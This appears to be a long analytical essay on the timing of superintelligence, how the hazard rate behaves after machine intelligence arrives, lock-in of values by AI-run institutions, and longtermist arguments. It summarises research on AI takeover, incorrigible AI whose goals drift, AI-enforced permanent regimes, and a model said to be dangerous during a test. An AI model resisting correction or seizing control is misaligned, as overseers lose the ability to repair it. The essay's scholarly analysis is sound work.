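Minimising the risk of extinction is only one possible aim. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who doesn't pull the trigger is safe.

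His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would give everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone would increase average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

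Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. His model resembles the one above, except that the danger of waiting is each person's 2.5% chance of dying per year instead of a 0.1% chance of extinction. The table below applies his formula to research that reduces the step risk by 10% a year.

| Step risk today | Best delay for minimising extinction | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive today |
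|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | None |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 9 years |
| 80% | 42 years | 14 years |

If the step risk is 50% today, someone who wants to maximise existing people's life expectancy would launch when it had fallen to about 19%, while someone who wants to minimise the risk of extinction would wait until it was below 1%. Their launch dates could differ by decades even if they agreed on all the facts.

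Bostrom finds that the delays get longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value a guaranteed normal lifespan more than a gamble on a very long one. He also notes that the best launch date varies by person, since an 80-year-old with heart disease has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child could safely wait for decades.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who have not been born. If humanity could last for millions of years, losing that future might outweigh all the deaths that occur while superintelligence is delayed. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the aim of minimising existential risk too, but had left this for later work that he might never do. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström accuses him of arguing for "AI accelerationism", which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.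 The accusation is fair to the extent that Bostrom often favours reaching powerful AI sooner, but he also favours slowing down in the final stage.

His reason is that he expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of replacing people exists and before companies release it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work, instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop such a system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely.

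Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the argument for waiting until the real system exists, because the system might already be dangerous before its release, as Mythos 5 was during a test. Bostrom's plan therefore works only if researchers can safely study such a system before they know how to make it safe.

### Why real progress may be more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about state risk applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They give an example in which technology speeds up but safety does not. To illustrate this with numbers, suppose the yearly hazard is 0.01 × A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls over calendar time as 1/(1 + t)² because laws and other protections improve. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 0.02, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 98%. If it grows faster, as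 (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

AI progress is uneven in this way. The doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic has not made vaccine trials or treaty negotiations twice as fast. Companies could also use AI to speed up defence, so it is better to ask which technologies to accelerate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may do more good than changing the speed of all technological progress.

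Some safety work also needs calendar time. Researchers may have to observe a system for months, and governments need time to write a law and find out whether it works. Suppose again that AI's step risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year, while the state risk is 0.1% a year. The step risk will be 3.5% if AI arrives in ten years and 5.9% if it arrives in five. Arriving early therefore avoids about 0.5 percentage points of state risk but adds 2.4 points of step risk. If safety research also went twice as fast, the step risk would fall to 3.5% in five years, so the effect of faster progress depends heavily on how much safety research AI can automate.

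Real policy is also far from the best policy in the models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much Americans should spend to reduce the danger. Policymakers in the United States value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year if the money were effective enough. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight.

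For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the relevant spending because it leaves out regulation and work aimed at smaller disasters, but even 100 times as much would be only $10 billion.

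Greater wealth might not close the gap if rivalry causes it. In 2019, a commenter on the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies the same idea to AI. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when an investment is very uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will act first.

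The delay model shows how much risk such a race could add. Suppose the true state risk to humanity is 0.1% a year, but a government sees a 1% yearly chance that a rival will destroy or conquer its country. If the government cares only about its own country, it will rationally wait 1.4 years and launch AI with a step risk of 8.7%. That is about nine times the 0.94% step risk under the best policy for humanity, which is to wait 22 years.

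### Can a pause buy the time?

Even if a delay would help, trying to bring one about could backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Governments might pause too early, achieve little, and find that nobody will agree to a second pause when it matters. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly afterwards. A system strict enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become a tool of oppression, or turn a temporary pause into a permanent one.

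A pause by whichever company is ahead would avoid most of these problems, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom notes that any lead is only a few months. If research reduces the step risk by 10% a year, a six-month pause would lower it only from 10% to 9.5%. The reduction would be much larger if he is right that this research progresses fastest once researchers have the real system.

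Longer delays would need an agreement, at least between the United States and China. Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord goes further, supporting a moratorium on superintelligence backed by a US–China deal that each side could verify. If either agreement covered only the most advanced AI, it would make little difference to growth in medicine or energy, where Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is strongest.

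## Does the risk fall once machine intelligence has arrived?

After the transition to machine intelligence, the hazard rate could fall to almost nothing, level off or keep rising. The models of delay in the previous section consider only the first possibility. They treat machine intelligence as a single dangerous step and assume that, if people survive its introduction, it protects them from everything else.

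### Three courses after the transition

The table gives an example of each course, counting from the moment when people have survived the transition.

| Course | Hazard in the example | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to almost nothing | 1 in 10 million a year | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Plateau | 1 in 10,000 a year | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
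| Continued rise | 1 in 10,000 a year at first, rising steadily by the same amount each century | 55% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

For the hazard to fall to 1 in 10 million, something would have to protect against nearly every danger, including dangers from technologies that do not exist yet, and the protection would have to last. That hazard is less than a tenth of the lowest estimated upper bound on the natural extinction rate, so the protection might have to cover asteroids and volcanoes too.

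A plateau requires only a danger that neither people nor machines remove, such as a standoff between armed rivals. At the constant hazard in the example, extinction comes after 10,000 years on average.

The hazard would keep rising if new dangers appeared faster than protections improved, or if the machines in charge failed to notice that their own actions were becoming more dangerous.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is high today find it especially hard to justify predicting a fall. They usually attribute the risk to new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. Anyone who believes in a time of perils therefore has to explain what will reverse the trend, and why it will do so soon.

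### Wisdom and space

One explanation is that people will become wiser. Sagan thought the danger came from gaining power without the wisdom to match, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to a child who could still acquire adult virtues such as patience and unity. A group can have virtues that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would reduce the risk enough. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's population already bears a twentieth of the harm from human extinction, so uniting the world would make the danger at most twenty times as important to its government. He thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that. Patience has a similar problem, because voters may reject a government that cares much more about the distant future than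 they do.

Thorstad's calculation leaves out much of what global unity could achieve. A united world would have no wars between countries and no race between them to build AI, so some dangers would disappear even if its government spent nothing extra on safety. But he is right that recent history gives little reason to expect such unity soon. He also doubts that growing wealth will make societies safe, because real governments spend less on safety than would be optimal in economic models.

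Another explanation for a fall in risk is that people will spread into space, where no single disaster could reach them all. This would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, so removing it would barely change his overall estimate of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth, and suspects that people able to spread a lethal disease across the Earth could also carry it to another planet.

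Settlements around distant stars would be safer. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that if nothing travels faster than light, these settlements might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this but doesn't expect such settlements for many millennia.

Machine intelligence could bring interstellar settlement much closer. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Distance would then protect settlements less, because faster spacecraft would leave them less time to prepare for an attack. If hostile spacecraft set off at half the speed of light towards a settlement 100 light years away, news of their launch could arrive 100 years before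 they did. At 99% of the speed of light, the settlers would have only one year's warning.

### Could AI end the danger?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad left out the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, because he thought it raised too many questions for a single paper. His doubts about rapid AI self-improvement count against a sudden end to the danger, but they do not rule out a gradual one.

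Part of the risk might fall even if AI doesn't protect anyone. If the danger of takeover is a step risk, it ends once people have introduced machine intelligence safely. But developers will keep building new systems, and each generation could be another step. If the first generation carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 90%. If every generation carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving a hundred is 37%.

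The other risks would fall only if AI reduced them, which it might do through foresight. Szilard, for example, would have known how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make if he had had a system that could predict the effects of a new technology before anyone built it. But people often knowingly create a danger because they fear that a rival will create it first.

AI could help rivals cooperate. Two countries could jointly design an AI whose goal was to enforce a treaty, and build all their military and police machines to obey the AI. This treaty would be less fragile than an ordinary one because neither country could easily change its mind and break it. Both countries would need a way to check the AI's goals, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

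A single world authority would reduce the risk further, because it would have no rival powers to fight. Suppose any two rival powers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of fighting a war that ends in human extinction. Two powers form only one pair, but ten powers form 45, which raises the total risk to about 0.45% a year. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI could make a single world authority possible. However, nobody outside such an authority would be able to correct its mistakes.

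David Bernard examined the whole argument in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Five of the conditions he discusses concern whether AI could make the risk fall and keep it low.

| What would have to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks | Engineered diseases may remain easier to spread than to stop, and preventing every attack could require surveillance that people would not accept |
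| Aligned AI can stop misaligned AI | Developers may have made the aligned system less capable in order to keep it safe |
| Aligned AI stays aligned | Its goals may drift, or somebody may tamper with it |
| No bad actor controls it | A system that does whatever its developers want would also serve malicious developers |
| No unforeseen danger arrives first | New technologies may keep creating dangers that nobody has thought of |

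If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, there would be a 33% chance that all five held. At 95% each, the chance would be 77%. The conditions probably support one another, because an AI good enough to prevent engineered pandemics would also be better at detecting tampering and spotting new dangers. People could also make up for some failures, for example by replacing a system whose goals had begun to drift.

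Rethink Priorities suggests a reader might reasonably give the whole argument a probability below 1%. That figure covers 18 conditions, including claims about ethics, aliens and whether future animals will have good lives, so it is not an estimate of whether the hazard will fall. The report quotes Shulman, who thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state with close to zero risk of catastrophe, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI.

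### Keeping a state of affairs for millions of years

A low hazard makes a long future likely only if it stays low, and no government has lasted more than a tiny fraction of a million years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that machine intelligence would make it feasible to preserve values and institutions for at least millions of years. They call a feature of the world locked in once the range of its plausible long-run outcomes has become much smaller.

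They first explain why past regimes did not last. Hitler planned a "Thousand-Year Reich", but foreign armies destroyed it after 12 years. Other regimes changed when their leaders died, when new technology favoured different values, or when soldiers joined a rebellion. A world government run by loyal machines would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would neither die nor rebel.

Such a government would have to remember exactly what it was for. Computers can store information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are n copies of each binary digit, where n is odd, and each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong at the next check. The chance that most of them are wrong is

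Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. If p is 1%, the chance is 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five, and about 1 in 80 million with nine. This works only if the errors are independent, since one fire could destroy nine copies in the same building. The institution would therefore store its copies in many parts of the world.

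Storing a text perfectly does not settle how to apply it. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing, for example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing an entire artificial mind that understands the values. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case, so that the answer depended less on how the case was described.

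Systems that act in the world also have to learn, and learning might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier version, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A regime that feared change above all else could even forbid research in philosophy and technology.

The three authors are most confident about information storage and a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep their goals, and they point out that nobody has yet solved how to align AI. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They discuss whether this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would choose it.

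### Why wealth might stop changing hands

Influence could also become fixed without anyone planning it. In a 2014 essay on machine intelligence and capital accumulation, Christiano started from a simple model in which whoever owns resources today owns what those resources produce tomorrow. Someone with 1% of the world's wealth who reinvested all of it would keep at least 1% forever. People who invested more than others would slowly come to own nearly everything. For example, if one group began with 1% and its wealth grew by 3% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, it would own more than half after 500 years.

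History has not followed this model, and Christiano thought the main reason was that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation. Someone who owns 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of world income, because most income goes to workers as wages. Governments also tax and redistribute wealth, and owners die, and their children and managers have different values.

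Machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. Someone who owned 1% of the machines would receive 1% of the income from the machines' work. Owners could design new machines to share their values, and a machine could manage a fortune forever without wanting to spend it on other things. If machines gained political rights, they could vote against redistribution. The division of wealth soon after the transition might therefore last for an extremely long time. Christiano found this plausible but far from certain, and he worried that machines with alien values might hold much of the wealth when the division became fixed.

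The model assumes property stays secure, but a government, an army or a more capable AI could take an owner's machines. Rapid growth in a few industries could also leave other investors behind, as it did the English aristocracy. Even if shares stayed fixed, people would not necessarily be safer, since two rivals could each keep half of the world's weapons.

### Would anything really be permanent?

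Many people who think about the distant future expect most effects of present actions to fade, with extinction the obvious exception. They can point out that nearly every empire has fallen. MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He argues that several causes of upheaval could end within decades of machine intelligence arriving. Rulers might stop ageing, parents and companies might choose the values of the next generation, and inventors might eventually discover almost every possible technology.

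A regime could become permanent in stages. A government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to find a way of keeping it for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To last indefinitely, the government would also have to keep reducing its chance of failure at each stage. If it had a 10% chance of losing power at every stage, it would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, its chance of staying in power indefinitely would be about 81%.

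The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the chance of failure would keep shrinking. Every past ruler has also had reasons to stay in power, and better tools for controlling people have often come with better tools for opposing control. Ageing may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. People might also refuse to create institutions that they could never change. If careful thought leads different societies to similar values, their starting points would matter less.

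MacAskill does not claim certainty, but he expects events this century to settle about a third of what is now uncertain about the value of the future. That is a large share for one century, though most of the uncertainty would remain.

### Stability can preserve a bad state

A society could be extremely safe from extinction and still be terrible. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the government, police and army with copies of it. He adds that a future dictatorship might not need to spy on its citizens, because it could design them to support it. People would survive in such a world but permanently lose their potential, so it would count as an existential catastrophe.

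Suppose that each year the world has a 1% chance of entering a good and permanently safe state, a 0.5% chance of entering a bad permanent state, and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Whichever happens first decides the outcome, so the long-run chance of each is proportional to its yearly chance.

| Outcome | Yearly chance | Eventual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good and permanently safe | 1% | 62.5% |
| Bad but permanently stable | 0.5% | 31.25% |
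| Extinction | 0.1% | 6.25% |

In this example, a bad lock-in is five times as likely as extinction. Doubling both lock-in rates would roughly halve the chance of extinction, to 3.2%, but would raise the chance of a bad lock-in to 32.3%. A policy that stabilizes the world as fast as possible can therefore reduce extinction risk while slightly increasing the existential risk from a bad lock-in.

Lock-in could also preserve the risk of extinction. Two AI-run blocs permanently committed to hostile values might keep their arsenals forever, and the risk would then stay constant. To make it fall permanently, people would have to lock in protection against catastrophe while leaving most other things open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that would resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as votes or moral reflection.

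### When a well-meaning AI cannot be corrected

The risk could also rise after an AI with good goals had taken charge, if the AI was not corrigible. Growiec and Prettner suggest several ways this could happen. People might learn that they had described the goals badly, rapid growth might create dangers that nobody had foreseen, or the AI might accidentally change its goals when building a successor. People would then be unable to repair the system, because the permanence that protects it from corruption would also prevent repairs.

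The trouble might take a long time to appear. For example, an AI's goals might include most of what people need but leave out fresh water. The AI would provide fresh water as long as producing the other things required it, but would stop once a new technology removed that requirement. Growth could also slowly poison the air, or deprive people of purpose until they could no longer look after themselves.

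Growiec and Prettner model these side effects by letting the hazard rise with consumption, while the AI does nothing to reduce it. In one version,

δ(t) = ε ln C(t),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and ε measures how dangerous growth is. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. If C starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, then ln C = gt, and the chance of surviving until t is

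S(t) = exp(−εgt²/2).

This tends to zero as t increases, so extinction is eventually certain. The average time until extinction is √(π/(2εg)).

With 30% growth and ε = 0.0001, the annual hazard reaches 0.3% after a century. Humanity has an 86% chance of surviving 100 years and a 2% chance of surviving 500, and it survives 229 years on average. Doubling the growth rate would shorten that average by about 29%.

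Growth of 30% a year could not really continue for 500 years. It would multiply consumption by about 10⁶⁵, which is more than the number of atoms in the Solar System. The second version of the model is more cautious and gives the hazard a ceiling, δₘₐₓ:

δ(t) = δₘₐₓ(1 − exp(−ζ(C(t) − 1))).

The number ζ determines how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling, where it levels off. Extinction is still certain eventually, but it could take far longer. Both formulas assume that growth under AI would be dangerous, so neither is evidence that it would be. They show what would follow if an AI caused such dangers and never learned to reduce them.

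A well-designed AI might avoid this problem. If its goal were to do what people would want after learning more, new information would change its plans without changing its goal. But it would be hard to specify such a goal correctly while people can still revise it.

### How little risk a cautious planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner ask how much of this danger would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. They imagine a planner who can either keep growth at 1.75% with no risk from AI, or let AI take over and raise growth to 30%. The planner discounts later years by 3% a year. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

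| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable δₘₐₓ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.0088% a year |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 0.000036% a year |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. At that value, a planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. A year that far ahead counts for 0.28% as much as a year now, which is why the two thresholds match. If the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never choose the takeover.

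The first two rows differ so much because, as in Jones's example, the value of consumption has no limit when γ is 1 but has one when γ is 1.5. The comparison leaves out longer lives and protection from other catastrophes. Including them would make more risk acceptable.

Growiec and Prettner also predict that AI without guaranteed safety would probably reduce humanity's expected lifespan to decades. For the average to be that short, early extinction must be nearly certain. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out immediately and otherwise survived for 100,000 years on average, its expected lifespan would still be 80,000 years.

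### Rival machines and new inventions

All of this assumes that one AI, or one government using AI, ends up in control. Growiec and Prettner expect this because software is easy to copy, so a small lead could grow quickly. If several powerful systems remained, they might fight over energy and materials. People might be unable to stop such a war, and could die in it even if none of the systems had the goal of harming them.

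Rivals could coexist safely if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this might be true between star systems, where an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. On Earth, advantages for defenders have never lasted. Castles and trenches worked until attackers found a way to defeat them. Even a peace based on strong defences would be at risk as long as new weapons were possible.

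The danger from new inventions could also continue under a single authority, since the power that worries Nielsen does not disappear when people learn to control AI. Some technologies meant to protect people could be dangerous too. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. According to Thorstad, leading writers on existential risk oppose research on asteroid deflection because of this danger, as people are more likely to use the technology for mining or war than for protection.

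The remaining risk depends partly on how many dangerous inventions are left. If there are 20 and each carries a 1% chance of extinction, people have an 82% chance of surviving them all. If there are 500, the chance is below 1%. Once people had invented everything worth inventing, this source of risk would stop growing, though existing weapons could still hold the risk at a constant level. Machine intelligence would speed up research, so people would reach that point sooner but face the remaining inventions in quick succession. They would be safer if AI could identify the dangerous ones before anybody built them.

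## What does a changing risk mean for attempts to influence the far future?

Longtermists think people should care especially about the far future, since almost everyone who will ever live may live then. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare the present to the first page of a novel. Many longtermists conclude that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else, but whether they are right depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. Surviving this century is worth far more if the world then becomes safe than if something else soon kills everyone.

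### What surviving a century is worth

Toby Ord devised a simple model of this in unpublished work. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed it further, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, turned it into a challenge to longtermists. (Thorstad cites Sittler under the name Thomas Adamczewski.)

In the model, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

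V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

A risk of 20% a century makes the future worth 4v, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

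fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it is worth the same whether it starts high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, while halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. Either way, the gain is 0.5v, the value of half a century of civilisation.

That large benefit could justify a great deal of spending. Jones found that substantial spending on AI safety can be worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. But the benefit is far smaller than the astronomical one longtermists often have in mind. Thorstad considers an action that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth. If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, that action gains the equivalent of less than ten months of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

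Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, later centuries are worth more because more people live in them, or live better. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, halving a 20% risk in this century gains 2.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 22.5v. At a risk of 0.2% the gains are 250v and about 250,000v, so growth strengthens the longtermist case much more when the risk is low. If value doesn't grow, halving a 20% risk in every century gains only 5v. People who think the danger is high and will stay high cannot also expect a very long future.

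### Falling and rising risk

When the risk varies, the gain is fr₁F, where r₁ is this century's risk and F is the value of getting through the century. The table shows the gain from halving this century's risk on each of three paths.

| Risk per century | F | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5v | 0.5v |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 8,001v | 800v |
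| 1% this century, then 20% in every later century | 5v | 0.025v |

On the falling path, anyone who survives the second century can expect about 9,999 more centuries. Someone who has survived only the present century has a 0.8 chance of surviving the next, so F is v + 0.8 × (v + 9,999v) = 8,001v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by ten percentage points, which is worth about 800v.

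On the rising path, halving the risk adds only half a percentage point to the chance of survival, and the future this protects is worth 5v. If the risk stayed at 1% forever, F would be 100v and the gain would be 0.5v, so the later rise makes survival today worth one twentieth as much. Someone who expects machine intelligence to make the world permanently more dangerous therefore has less reason to reduce today's smaller risks for the sake of the distant future.

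Risk also has to fall soon. The next table applies Thorstad's formula to dangerous periods of different lengths, again with a 20% risk per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if the later risk is 1% | Gain if the later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8.1v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4.4v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v |

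Thorstad thinks a quick and deep enough fall in risk is improbable, and concludes that a high estimate of present risk may weaken the case for making risk reduction an overwhelming priority. But the longtermist case does not require the fall to be likely. Suppose someone gives the falling path a 1% chance and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk. The expected gain from halving this century's risk is 0.01 × 800v + 0.99 × 0.5v, or about 8.5v, and 94% of it comes from the unlikely path. Sittler argues more generally that people who are unsure which model is right should concentrate on the possibilities in which the future is very large. This is a good answer to Thorstad if the chance is 1%, but a weaker one if it is one in a billion, because the decision would then rest on a probability that nobody can estimate.

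On the same figures, moving from the constant path to the falling one raises the value of the future from 4v to about 6,400v. Raising the chance of that move by one percentage point would add about 64v, over a hundred times as much as halving this century's risk while staying on the constant path. An AI that could keep other dangers low might therefore do more good that way than by preventing any one disaster this century.

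Rising risk can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a fund could halve the risk in this century or the next, but not both.

| Risk this century | Risk next century | Risk after that | Gain from acting now | Gain from acting next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.025v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 20% | 0.01% | 40v | 990v |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,000v | 0.4v |

Saving is most valuable when the danger is still to come and will then pass. If the danger never passes, waiting is still better than acting now, but neither achieves much. If the danger is already here, waiting wastes almost the whole opportunity. The table is based on the assumption that money can take effect in the same century it is spent. Safety research may take decades, so preparing for a dangerous century may mean spending money before that century begins.

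### Is this the most influential time in history?

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history" is probably false. He measured a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount directly, rather than investing it. He asked whether people alive now are among the very most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars.

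MacAskill's first argument is about what to believe before looking at any evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has one chance in a million trillion of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that to even 10% would take evidence about ten million times more likely if we were among the most influential than if we were not. A medical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of significance is only about three times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't, and MacAskill thought informal arguments about AI could hardly be much stronger evidence.

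He compared the claim to a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. The natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack. Likewise, if we work out that we live at the turning point of history, we should suspect our reasoning. People have made this mistake before. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

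MacAskill's other argument is inductive. People's influence over the long-run future has grown because their knowledge has grown, so people in later centuries should have more influence than we do. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and could have done nothing about an asteroid, and even in 1970 nobody knew about nuclear winter. The European in 1600 would also have held moral views that most people now reject, for example about slavery and women, and would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on trying to improve the long-run future.

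He accepted that some facts about the present are unusual. Civilisation is still small and lives on one planet, so a given sum is a larger share of total resources than it will be later. Economic growth is also far too fast to last for even 10,000 years. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. But that period contains a hundred centuries, so splitting the 10% equally gives each century only 0.1%.

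Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the question. Parfit thought this period was decisive because people might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. If we knew that version was true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

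Mogensen proposes assuming only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people in his example, is the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion. The prior is still low, but evidence could plausibly overcome it.

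Another reason to distrust a prior that treats our century as typical is that it can imply a risk of extinction too low to be established by a counting argument that ignores weapons and disease. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, and every century is equally dangerous, the risk of extinction this century must be about one in a billion.

Mogensen also questions the inductive argument, because it is strange to call earlier people less influential when they can affect everyone who comes after them. MacAskill gets this result by leaving out investment, in which he includes time spent winning people over to altruism. Yet he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen cannot find a principle that separates the two. Defining investment as any use of resources for the sake of the distant future would make everything longtermists do for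 that future count as investment.

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. His earlier view had relied on broad historical trends, which suggested that no particular decade was likely to be special. Since 2017 he had informally compared predictions from such trends with predictions based on how things work in detail, and he thought the detailed ones had done better on the coronavirus, the arrival of a vaccine, solar power and AI. He also said that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, and that this is a reason to think the next five to ten years unusual.

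MacAskill admits that he kept no formal record, so he may remember his successes better than his failures. He also notes that superforecasters do not share his views, although they have since turned out to be too cautious about AI progress. Their error supports his view on the speed of change, but it is weaker evidence that a dollar does more good now than later, because faster progress could also give later people better opportunities. Still, people deciding whether to save only need to judge whether the present is more influential than the times to which they could pass on their money. That is much easier to believe than the claim MacAskill originally rejected, which compared the present with the whole of history.

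### Spending now or investing for later

One reason to save money and spend it later is that it earns compound interest. MacAskill calculated in 2020 that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return were one percentage point higher than economic growth, its share of the world economy would grow sevenfold over that time. Later people may also choose projects better. If we had a 60% chance of picking a project that works and our successors had an 80% chance, each dollar would do a third more good if they spent it, even without interest.

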